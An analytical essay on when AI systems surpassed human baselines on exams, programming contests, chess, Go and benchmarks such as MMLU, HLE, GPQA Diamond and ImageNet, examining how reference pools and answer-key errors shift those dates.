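Converting the percentiles back into points shows which crossing dates depend on the reference group. The last two scores in this table are calculated from Martínez's mean and a standard deviation of 35.

| Human baseline | Score | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Median February taker, Illinois | 264 | March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Most common pass mark | 270 | March 2023 (GPT-4) |
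| Median July taker, Illinois | 282 | March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Average first-time taker | 288 | March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Median person who passed | About 301 | Unclear, probably by spring 2025 |
| 90th percentile of first-time takers | About 332 | Unknown |

The first four baselines have the same date because GPT-4 scored 85 points more than ChatGPT and passed them all at once. It was about three points short of the median new lawyer, close enough for the wording of the prompt to matter. GPT-4's multiple-choice score fell to about 150 when the prompt simply told it to answer the question, and rose to about 164 when the prompt included sample questions and worked answers. Adding the reported 140 for written work gives totals of about 290 and 304. With the better prompt, GPT-4 would have passed the median new lawyer in March 2023, provided the essay marks were fair.

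If we keep to the reported score, the crossing came later, but we can't date it because there seems to be no full bar exam result for a later model. In *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024), GPT-4o got 15 of 20 sample multiple-choice questions right. That is 75%, about the same as GPT-4, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 53% to 89%. The study also left out the bar exam's essays, which were GPT-4's weak point.

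Law school exams provide better evidence on written answers. Professors at the University of Maryland gave their spring 2025 finals to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), o3 earned three A+s and no grade below a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a D and a B+. The median new lawyer was only three points ahead of GPT-4, and o3 wrote some of the best answers in several classes, so o3 would very probably have outscored that lawyer on the bar exam. A model released between GPT-4 and o3 may have done so first.

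Grades on a curve are a kind of percentile too, so they depend on that year's class. The Maryland professors repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, which got two A+s and nothing below a B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) quotes their view that this was "far short of superhuman" and possibly worse than o3's result. The model may have been no better than o3 at law exams, or the students may have improved, since the same answer earns a lower grade in a stronger class. With only eight exams, and grades capped at A+, the results don't show which explanation is right.

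A direct comparison with law professors avoids this problem. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 contract law questions and then judged answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The questions covered only one area of law and the professors weren't marking a bar exam, but the result makes it hard to believe that the median new lawyer was still ahead by 2026.

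### AIME and the "top 500 students"

The reference group is much more selective for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour exam for strong high-school students. It has 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, so guessing hardly helps. Students qualify through an easier contest, either the AMC 10 or the AMC 12, which is the harder of the two. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs both stages, invites at least the top 2.5% from the AMC 10 and the top 5% from the AMC 12, according to its *AMC Policies*. In recent years it has invited more, including roughly the top 13% to 15% from the AMC 12. The median student invited from the AMC 12 therefore scored at about the 93rd percentile of everyone who took it.

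On both 2024 versions of the AIME, the median score was 5 out of 15. GPT-4o averaged fewer than two correct answers on those exams. OpenAI reported that o1-preview averaged 6.7 with a single attempt. So even counting only publicly available models and single attempts, AI passed the median AIME taker in September 2024.

The year of the exam matters because the problems and the students change. The median score was 4 in 2023, 5 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, so a score of 5 was above the median in 2023 but below it in 2025. OpenAI used the 2024 problems, so the 2024 median is the right comparison.

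OpenAI's announcement made a bolder claim about the full version of o1, placing it among the top 500 students in the country based on a score of 13.9. To get that score, o1 generated 1,000 answers to each problem, and a trained scoring program chose among them. It scored 12.5 when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 11.1 with a single attempt, which is all a student gets.

A score of 11 is still excellent. The tutoring company Pengi's *Math competition performance 2022 2023 roundup* lists 11 points as enough for the top 2.5% on the 2023 exams and 13 as enough for the top 1%. If no more than 20,000 students sat the exam, the top 2.5% was at most 500 people, so a single attempt by o1 might have placed in the top 500 that year. But o1 was tested on the 2024 exams, where students scored about a point higher on average, so 11 is less impressive there.

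The number 500 probably comes from the next stage of the competition. MAA selects about 500 students a year for two national olympiads, the USAMO for students who took the AMC 12 and the USAJMO for those who took the AMC 10. OpenAI also wrote that 13.9 was above the USAMO cutoff, but an AIME score alone doesn't decide who qualifies. In 2024, MAA added ten times the AIME score to the student's AMC score. Areteem's *USAMO and USAJMO Qualification Cutoffs* lists the minimum total for students who took the AMC 12A as 245 if they took the first AIME of 2024 and 220 if they took the second.

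To reach the higher cutoff, o1 would have needed 106 out of 150 on the AMC 12A with an AIME score of 13.9, or 134 with an AIME score of 11.1. OpenAI's announcement didn't include an AMC score, so it doesn't show that o1 would have qualified by either method.

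## What does a contest rating show?

Exams such as the AIME give every student the same problems and count the points. Players in chess and programming contests have ratings instead, which depend on whom they beat and whom they lose to. Most rating systems follow the one that Arpad Elo designed for chess. If player A has a rating of R_a and player B a rating of R_b, the share of the points that A can expect from games between them is

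E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score half the available points. A player rated 415 points above an opponent is expected to score about 92% of them. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. In a system where one game can change a rating by up to 20 points, the higher-rated player in this example would gain less than two rating points for a win and lose about 18 for a defeat.

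Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave them unchanged. A rating therefore measures strength relative to a particular pool of competitors, and an 1800 in chess can't be compared with an 1800 in programming. A rating's percentile, like an exam score's, also depends on who is counted: everyone who has ever had a rating, people who competed recently, or the entrants to a single contest.

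### How a model gets a rating

The website Codeforces hosts programming contests that typically last two hours or a little more. Competitors write programs to solve problems of increasing difficulty, and a program earns points only if it passes hidden tests within limits on time and memory.

Researchers usually run a model on past contests, work out where it would have finished, and find the rating that fits that place. In *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the Elo formula to calculate each human entrant's chance of beating the model, then adjust the model's rating until the sum of those chances matches its rank. Suppose every entrant is rated 1500 and the model beats 90% of them. Its rating is then 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 1882. If the entrants were all rated 1900, the same result would give the model a rating of about 2282.

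The rating depends on which contests the researchers choose, although in theory it shouldn't, because the calculation allows for how strong the other contestants are. OpenAI's o1-mini got 1197 in contests open to everyone and 1906 in a division for people with ratings of 1600 or less. These ratings are at about the 58th and 97th percentiles of all the human ratings that Quan and colleagues collected.

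A model's rating also depends on the rules for attempts and time. Quan and colleagues allowed eight submissions per problem and ignored the time a model took. OpenAI allowed ten in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Contestants score more points for solving a problem quickly, so a model has an advantage because it can work on all the problems at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave its o3 model the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts.

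Software that chooses between a model's answers can add hundreds of points to its rating. OpenAI trained a version of o1 specially for programming contests, and its rating was 1807 without such software. Rejecting programs that failed the sample tests raised this to 2092, and a more elaborate selection method raised it to 2214. *Solvita* (2026) reports a similar effect for three newer models, which were rated between 2700 and 2850 alone and at least 3000 inside a system that repeatedly revised their work.

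Ratings from different researchers are therefore only roughly comparable. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists a rating of 2590 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported a higher rating, 2724, for an early version of o3, which it had presented a year before GPT-5.2 came out. But GPT-5.2 has the higher percentile, 99.9 compared with 99.8 for o3.

### Who is in the pool?

OpenAI compares its models with active Codeforces competitors. Quan and colleagues used the public ratings of all participants in November 2024. The table shows where the same ratings fall in each group.

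| Model | Rating | Percentile given by OpenAI | Percentile among all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 93rd |
| Contest-tuned o1 | 1807 | 93rd | 96th |
| Contest-tuned o1, full selection method | 2214 | 98th | 99th |

The choice of pool matters most for GPT-4o. In the wider pool, the lowest 15% have ratings below 480. Many are probably newcomers, since Quan and colleagues describe ratings as starting at zero and climbing over the first few contests. GPT-4o easily outscores this group, but that shows little about how it compares with regular competitors.

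A Codeforces user, 123gjweq2, excluded newcomers by counting only people who had entered at least six contests and competed in the previous six months. In 2024 that left 89,352 people with a median rating of 1143, compared with 1073 for all participants. A rating of 1900 was at the 94th percentile of this group but almost the 97th percentile of all participants, so the share of people rated above 1900 was about twice as large in this group.

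Percentiles also hide most of the differences between top ratings. o1-preview is rated 450 points above GPT-4o, which puts it 51 percentiles higher. o3 is rated 510 points above the best version of the contest-tuned o1 but is less than two percentiles higher, because so few people have ratings that high. By the Elo formula, o3 would still finish ahead of the o1 version in about 95% of contests.

### The 98th percentile on Codeforces and the 49th at the olympiad

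OpenAI's announcement put the contest-tuned o1 at the 93rd percentile on Codeforces and the 49th at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school pupils. The gap is larger when both results use the same selection method. At the olympiad, the model generated 10,000 candidate solutions per problem and used the full selection method to pick 50 to submit. With that method, it reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces.

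Anyone can open a Codeforces account, and the pool includes students, professional programmers and people practising for job interviews. The IOI pool has only a few hundred contestants, whom their countries choose through national competitions. About half of them win a medal, with gold going to roughly the top twelfth, silver to the next sixth and bronze to the next quarter (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). The contest-tuned o1 scored 213 out of 600 and narrowly missed bronze.

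The contests differ in other ways. IOI contestants have ten hours over two days for six problems, and they get partial credit, which Codeforces usually doesn't give. But if the model was equally good at both contests, the median IOI contestant would have a Codeforces rating of about 2200, which only 1% or 2% of competitors reach. That rating is plausible for pupils who made their national teams, so the difference between the pools of competitors could explain the whole gap.

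AI systems quickly moved up the rankings in the olympiad, which has a narrower pool of contestants. OpenAI later ran o3 on the 2024 problems, and the model scored 396, above the gold threshold of about 360. In 2025 an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran an NVIDIA system during the contest under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, but it used the new problems before their public release.

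### When did AI pass the median competitor?

AI passed the median Codeforces competitor in 2022 or 2023, depending on which competitors are counted. In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which generated large numbers of programs and chose a few to submit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that it finished in the top 54.3% on average over ten contests, just below the median entrant. But AlphaCode's estimated rating was 1238, which *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) places in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months.

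AlphaCode was therefore at about the 46th percentile of entrants and the 72nd percentile of recent users. Regular competitors are probably stronger than occasional ones, and they make up a larger share of the entrants in a typical contest than of a list that counts each user once. The 46th percentile also depends on an estimate of how long AlphaCode would have taken. With the smallest possible time penalties, it would have finished in the top 48.4%, just above the median.

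AlphaCode's successor, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile in 2023, far enough above the median that such details don't matter. But the public couldn't use AlphaCode. Of the OpenAI models in the table, o1-preview was the first above the median, in September 2024. GPT-4o was well below the median in both pools.

### The top 1% and the best human

The top 1% starts at a rating of 2157 among all participants and a little below 2400 in 123gjweq2's stricter pool. OpenAI's o3, presented in December 2024, has a rating of 2724, which is above both thresholds. If unreleased models count, AI reached the top 1% that month. The contest-tuned o1 has a rating of 2214, which is above only the lower threshold, and OpenAI didn't publish that result until February 2025.

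OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active competitors, but wrote that the very best people were still much stronger. In 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark annotated by olympiad medallists, supported this by finding that the best model without external tools solved none of the hard problems on its first attempt. A model can fail these problems and still have a high rating. In OpenAI's tests, o3 solved three of the 24 problems with a difficulty rating of 3000 or more, while the Elo formula predicts that a person with o3's rating would solve about one.

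By rating alone, AI was still behind the best human in early 2026. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reported a rating of 3455 for the model, based on a single attempt at each of 222 medium and hard problems from 2025. The top human in May had a rating of 3792, according to the page *Codeforces rating distribution*. At that 337-point gap, the model would finish ahead of that person in only about 13% of contests. The top human rating also changes over time, and was 4009 in November 2024.

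Live contests give a clearer answer. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finished first in three Codeforces rounds in March 2026. Two were Division 2 rounds, mainly for people rated up to 2100, so winning them shows little about how the system compares with the best humans. The third was open to everyone and included some of the site's top-ranked competitors. Codeforces restricts the use of AI, and the team delayed submitting its complete set of solutions until the human contestants had nearly finished. The system won even though late submissions earn fewer points.

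Some top competitors may miss a given round, but the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo bring together 12 of the best. In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. It also won the other division, where contestants try to find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem. An OpenAI model had come second in that division the year before, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

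| Human baseline | AI system that passed it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Median recent Codeforces user | AlphaCode | February 2022 |
| Median entrant to a Codeforces contest | AlphaCode 2 | 2023 |
| Top 1% on Codeforces | o3 | December 2024 |
| Best entrant in an open Codeforces round | GrandCode | March 2026 |
| Best of 12 AtCoder algorithm finalists | OpenAI's system | July 2026 |
| Best IOI contestant | NVIDIA's system | August 2026 |

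OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. That would have put it in first place, ahead of the best human team, because no human team solved the hardest problem.

### The average person isn't in the pool

The median Codeforces competitor is much better at programming than most adults, who can't write a program and would solve none of the problems. In Quan and colleagues' tests, a version of GPT-4o passed 37% of its attempts at the easiest problems, although it was rated below most competitors. AI must have passed the average adult at programming before any of the dates in the table, but Codeforces ratings can't show when.

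Chess ratings cover much more of the human range. AI Impacts takes 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, as the highest human rating. By the Elo formula, the beginner could expect to score about one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen. The first complete chess program, from 1957, may have played at about 800, but AI Impacts could not find the original evidence. In 2006 a program called Rybka was rated 2902, above both Carlsen's later peak and the 2851 of Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human. By these dates, chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human.

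The more famous date for chess is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. Using that date would shorten the crossing to 40 years, but the weaker player can win a short match, so AI Impacts prefers the ratings.

Go's ranks also cover beginners, running from 30 kyu through the amateur ranks to 9 dan professional. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. The start date is uncertain because early programs rarely played in tournaments, but they seem to have passed beginners by 1987. The end date is clearer, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. A later version, announced that October, won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which is equivalent to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Even if the May version had been lucky and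 would normally have won only 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have been his equal.

### How the starting point shortens the crossing

If a rating pool leaves out beginners, researchers can time AI's rise through the human range only from when it matches the weakest people in the pool. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives an example from limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker. Programs took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. But a program from about 1983 already seemed better than a first-time player, so the rise from beginner level would have taken more than 30 years. The date when programs passed beginners is hard to establish because developers tested them mostly against professionals.

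We can estimate the size of this effect in chess. From 1957 to 2006, the best program gained an average of about 43 Elo points a year. At that pace, a program would take 32 years to go from an average player's 1500 to Carlsen's 2882. If the pool contained only players at the professional level of 2200 or above, it would cross the range in 16 years. Actual progress wasn't that steady, but with the narrower pool, the same programs would have seemed to cross the human range three times as fast.

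Programming contests show a similar pattern. AI took about four years to go from the level of the median recent Codeforces user to that of the winner of an open round. The contest-tuned o1 was still just below the median IOI contestant in September 2024, and AI reached the level of the best contestant less than two years later. The IOI crossing was shorter at least partly because the median IOI contestant is much stronger than the median Codeforces user.

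AI crossed the human range much faster in programming than in chess, probably mostly because AI was progressing faster. The pool of contestants doesn't explain the difference. The distance from the median of all Codeforces participants to the top rating in May 2026 is about 2,700 points, more than the distance from beginner to champion in chess. Elo points in the two pools aren't equivalent, but even a chess crossing measured from professional level would take four times as long as the one on Codeforces.

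## How do errors in the answer key limit expert scores?

Most benchmarks compare each answer with a stored key, though chess is scored by game results and Codeforces by running the submitted program. People write the keys, so some contain errors. Experts lose points when an error in the key contradicts their correct answer, so an expert baseline understates how much they know.

### What wrong keys do to a score

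Let a be a solver's true accuracy, e the share of questions with a wrong key, and q the chance that a wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. On the questions with a right key, the solver scores by being right, which adds a(1 − e). On the others, the solver scores only by making the same mistake as the key, which adds (1 − a)eq. The total is

measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)eq.

With four options, q is 1/3 if mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong answers. If 8% of the keys are wrong, a perfect expert scores 92%, and an expert who is right 85% of the time scores 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.08 × 1/3, or about 79%. Wrong keys lower the top of the human range more than the bottom. Someone who is right 60% of the time loses less than four points, and someone who guesses at random loses nothing, because a guess is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one.

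If experts and a model answer the same questions and the formula holds for both, the more accurate side still scores higher, so errors in the answer key don't change the date when the model passes the experts. The date does change if the human baseline comes from a test with fewer errors in its key than the test used to score the model, or if one side gives the key's wrong answers more often than the other.

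The formula assumes independence, meaning that solvers are equally accurate whether or not the key is right, and match a wrong key only by accident. Without that assumption, the score is a(1 − e) + re, where a is accuracy on correctly keyed questions, e is the share of questions that are wrongly keyed, and r is the share of those on which the solver gives the keyed answer. For the 85% expert, independence makes r only 5%.

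Experts who share the question writer's misconceptions give more of the key's wrong answers, so their r is higher. If specialists had to agree with each answer before it entered the key, they agreed with the wrong ones too, and their r is close to 100%. The errors therefore barely lower their score, while an outside expert loses a point for each of those questions they answer correctly.

The people who scored 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, may also have shared some of the key's mistakes. Stanford AI Lab cites an error rate of up to 5% for GSM8K, which would put the ceiling at 95%, below the human score. Either flaws caused people to lose points on fewer than 5% of the questions, or people misread some questions the same way the question writers did.

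Models can learn wrong keys from their training data. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for probable labelling errors. One reward model, a type of model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks' sources, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, and they saw the effect only on tests of which answer people prefer, not on factual questions.

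### MMLU's expert score

On MMLU, the human baseline and the models' scores are based on different answer keys. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for professional exams. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Guessing gives 25%, so someone who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest would score about the same.

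The same paper puts expert accuracy at 89.8%, but no experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues looked up 95th-percentile scores on the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where they couldn't find a figure, they made what they call an educated guess. The 89.8% is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical team with a top-5% exam taker in each subject, and they don't report how much of it is guesswork.

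Exam boards check their keys carefully, but the students who built MMLU copied questions and answers from many websites and textbooks. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, tracing them to their original source where they could. They judged first whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the key marked that option as correct. They found flaws in more than 9% of the sample. Some of the most flawed subjects have few questions, so weighting by subject size lowers the estimate for the whole benchmark to 6.49%.

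If all of those flaws were wrong answers in the key, the ceiling would be 93.5%, less than four points above the expert estimate. If every subject were weighted equally, the ceiling would be at most 91%, about a point above the estimate.

In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had flaws. GPT-4o scored 60% overall and 91% on the questions that passed the check. Those scores imply that it gave the keyed answer to about 37% of the flawed questions, far more than the 3% expected if its errors were independent of the key's errors. One reason is that some of the flawed questions are unclear, and a good solver can often still work out their keyed answers.

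In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answer key. That is possible, but many law questions are flawed only because they don't say that US law applies, and a model that assumes US law can get those right without having seen them before.

The 89.8% expert score comes from exams with better answer keys, so it needs adjusting before we compare it with a model's score. With a 6.49% error rate, the formula gives experts about 84% on MMLU as it stands. If half the flawed questions are merely unclear, and experts match the key on half of those, the figure is nearly 86%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, which is above both figures.

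| Human baseline on MMLU | Score | First model to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 34.5% | GPT-3, May 2020 (43.9%) |
| Expert estimate, adjusted for wrong keys | 84% to 86% | GPT-4, March 2023 (86.4%) |
| Expert estimate as published, 32 attempts | 89.8% | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (90.0%) |
| Expert estimate as published, one attempt | 89.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (90.4%) |

AI had passed the crowd workers before MMLU came out in September 2020. Google announced the better-known crossing in December 2023, calling Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. For that result, the model wrote 32 solutions to each question. If enough of them agreed, the most common answer counted, and otherwise the model's single most likely answer did. With only one answer per question, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

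Gemini Ultra's lead over the experts was about 0.2 points, less than the half-point margin of error on a test of this size, and the expert figure is itself partly guesswork. Single-attempt scores took another six months to pass the expert figure of 89.8%. Claude 3 Opus reached 86.8% in March 2024 and GPT-4o reached 88.7% in May. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored 90.4% with a prompt that included five worked examples and let it reason before answering. Without the examples it scored 88.3%, and no model passed 89.8% under those conditions until o1-preview in September.

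Adjusting for errors in the answer key therefore moves the date when AI passed MMLU's experts by more than the dispute over Gemini Ultra's 32 attempts does. The adjusted date is nine months before Google's announcement and 15 months before the first single-attempt score above 89.8%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Designers who keep only questions that models get wrong will accumulate questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI used this filter to build Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Human reviewers saw a contributor's question only if several leading models had got it wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed the filter. If only 5% of the attempts had wrong keys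 and the models were marked wrong on all of them, these would make up 27% of what reached the reviewers.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had little time to catch errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents. FutureHouse used its software and human reviewers to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading.

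Phan and colleagues replied with their own audits and revised their paper. Experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of 300 questions, and on about 18% of a set from biology, chemistry and health, or 25% of that set if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues argue that such disagreement is normal on material this hard, and that doctors, for example, often disagree with one another. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the test they intend to keep updating.

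The reply is partly convincing. If one objection is enough to count an answer as wrong, most of the gap between 18% and 29% disappears, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much doubt should count as an error. But a question on which specialists disagree is a poor test of models even if the answer in the key turns out to be right.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each one, several models attempted it eight times, and the team's own specialists made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. They couldn't settle the remaining 689, often because a question depended on unstated assumptions or on expertise they lacked.

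Many of the repairs behind the 73% figure changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, which doesn't affect scores, so the share of wrong keys is smaller. We can estimate the share of questions whose problem or answer changed from the models' results. Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on the text questions with such changes, and by about 8 to 12 points across all the text questions. The changed questions must therefore make up roughly a quarter of the total, close to FutureHouse's figure.

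| Who checked | Questions | Share disputed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | 300 questions | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues, one objection enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | 29% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text questions | About 26% (implied) |

Some corrections are debatable. One HLE question concerns a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asks what share of the words is accepted if both models are the same. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from one calculation to the next. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who measured the share might get less than 1.

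Using models' answers as evidence when correcting the answer key could also have biased it towards the models. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions after the correction, compared with 43% on the whole corrected test. Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on both sets of questions, so any such bias is probably small.

On HLE, the models mostly didn't reproduce the errors in the answer key. They scored between 8% and 20% on the changed questions before the repair and between 43% and 52% afterwards, so many of their answers had been right but marked wrong. If every key that Phan and colleagues' reviewers disputed is wrong, an expert who answered every question correctly would score only about 85% on the original test, so an expert baseline of 90% would be too high.

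### Why models score 96% on GPQA Diamond

Models seem to score higher on GPQA Diamond than some estimates of the answer key's error rate should allow. If 10% of the questions had wrong answers in the key, a perfect solver would score 90%, but Vals AI lists a best score of 95.45% and Artificial Analysis lists one of 96.3%.

One of GPQA's makers had expected mistakes. When critics found a faulty physics question, he replied in a post hosted by NYU that there were surely many more. He estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions were sound, and guessed that the true share was near the top of that range. The 74% is the expert validators' adjusted score on the wider set, so it doesn't reflect the selection that produced Diamond.

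According to the post, a question qualified for Diamond if both expert validators chose the keyed answer, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Each question could therefore have at most one wrong answer from the validators, so their roughly 75 wrong answers on Diamond fell on about 75 different questions. On those questions, only one expert's agreement supports the key.

An invented example shows how many wrong keys might survive even the stricter requirement that both experts agree. Suppose a fifth of the keys in the wider set are wrong. Experts choose the keyed answer 75% of the time if it is right and 25% of the time, by chance, if it is wrong, which averages to the 65% that they actually scored. Both experts then agree with 56% of the right keys and 6% of the wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

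(0.2 × 0.25²) / (0.2 × 0.25² + 0.8 × 0.75²) ≈ 3%.

If experts have the same misconceptions as the writers and agree with half of the wrong keys, the share is about 12%. The true share depends on how often experts make the same mistakes as the writers, which nobody measured. The post suggests having writers and validators talk through each question together.

Later audits of Diamond report widely different error rates. Land and Bikel flagged 6 of the 165 questions they analysed, or 3.6%. They looked for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the keyed answer. This method can't detect a wrong key that strong models have learned, and no scientist checked the six. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned summary, describes an audit that found up to 12% of questions broken across GPQA and two other benchmarks.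 It says the broken questions explain why models had stalled at 92% to 93% on Diamond, but models have since scored higher. *Humanity's Last Hallucination*, a self-published audit, reports that at least 26% of questions are defective.

To test these estimates, the last column shows how often a model that answers every sound question correctly would also have to match the key on bad questions to reach 96.3%.

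| Share of bad questions | Score without any of them | Bad questions the model must match |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | None |
| 5% | 95% | 26% |
| 10% | 90% | 63% |
| 26% | 74% | 86% |

If 3% of the questions are bad, a model could score 96.3% without getting credit for any of them. If 5% are bad, it could reach that score by answering the rest correctly and guessing on the bad ones, since a guess among four options matches the answer key 25% of the time. If 10% or more are bad, guessing on them would not be enough to reach 96.3%.

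A model could still match the answer key on most of the flawed questions if the keyed answers remain recognisable. The physics question that started the argument misuses a technical term and contains a wrong formula. One validator answered it incorrectly, but later accepted the key and called the error careless. The validator added that checking the options against certain mathematical conditions would have revealed the keyed answer. A careful audit would count this question as defective, even though it doesn't lower the highest achievable score.

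The maker offers another explanation, that models may learn to predict question writers' typical mistakes. He argues that above the ceiling, a higher score increasingly reflects this skill instead of better science. Models could also have memorised the key, because the questions have been public since 2023. The HLE results make it seem less likely that models copy wrong keys wholesale, although a model might know one benchmark's key and not another's.

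On the simplest reading, only about 3% to 5% of Diamond's answer keys are wrong, and most of the other flaws are harmless. Wrong keys would then explain few of the points the experts lost. If 3.6% of the keys are wrong, the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's panel corresponds to a true accuracy of about 72%. The models of September 2024 lost points to the same keys, so correcting them would not change the date when the models passed the panel.

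### ImageNet's 5.1%

ImageNet shows how much a new answer key can change a seemingly settled date for AI passing human level. In its yearly contest, models had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photo belonged to. The key listed only one category per photo, even if the photo showed several things, and allowing five guesses partly made up for this.

AI Impacts says AI took three years to cross the human range on ImageNet, ending when it reached the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators. The contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, tested both annotators in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015). The better one practised on 500 photos and then labelled 1,500. The other, who had an error rate of 12.0%, practised on only 100 and labelled 258. The 5.1% became the standard figure for human performance, although it is one person's result.

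| Human baseline on ImageNet | Error rate | First contest or published result below it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 19% | 2012 (15.3%) |
| Weaker trained annotator | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Better trained annotator | 5.1% | February 2015 (4.9%) |

If the weaker annotator represents trained people, AI crossed the range in one year instead of three. But the 2013 winner beat that annotator by 0.3 points, and the margin of error from 258 photos is about 4 points. The 4.9% in the last row came from several Microsoft networks combined. No single network got below 5.1% until December 2015, when another Microsoft model reached 4.5%, the figure AI Impacts uses.

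Relabelling then cast doubt on the 2015 date. Gema and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Beyer and others that found quirks in ImageNet's labels had probably exaggerated models' progress. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues asked trained people to relabel 40,000 photos from ImageNet and a newer version of it, accepting every category that a photo showed. They then tested five trained people and many models against the new answer key.

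Only the latest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the original ImageNet photos, people were still 4 points ahead of the best model in the 590 object categories, which leave out animals such as the dog breeds that people find hard to tell apart. By this standard, AI reached the level of a trained human five years later than the usual date, and took eight years instead of three to get there from the untrained level. The new key is only one reason for the difference, because Shankar and colleagues also allowed one guess instead of five and trained their annotators more thoroughly.

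## When did models match expert forecasters?

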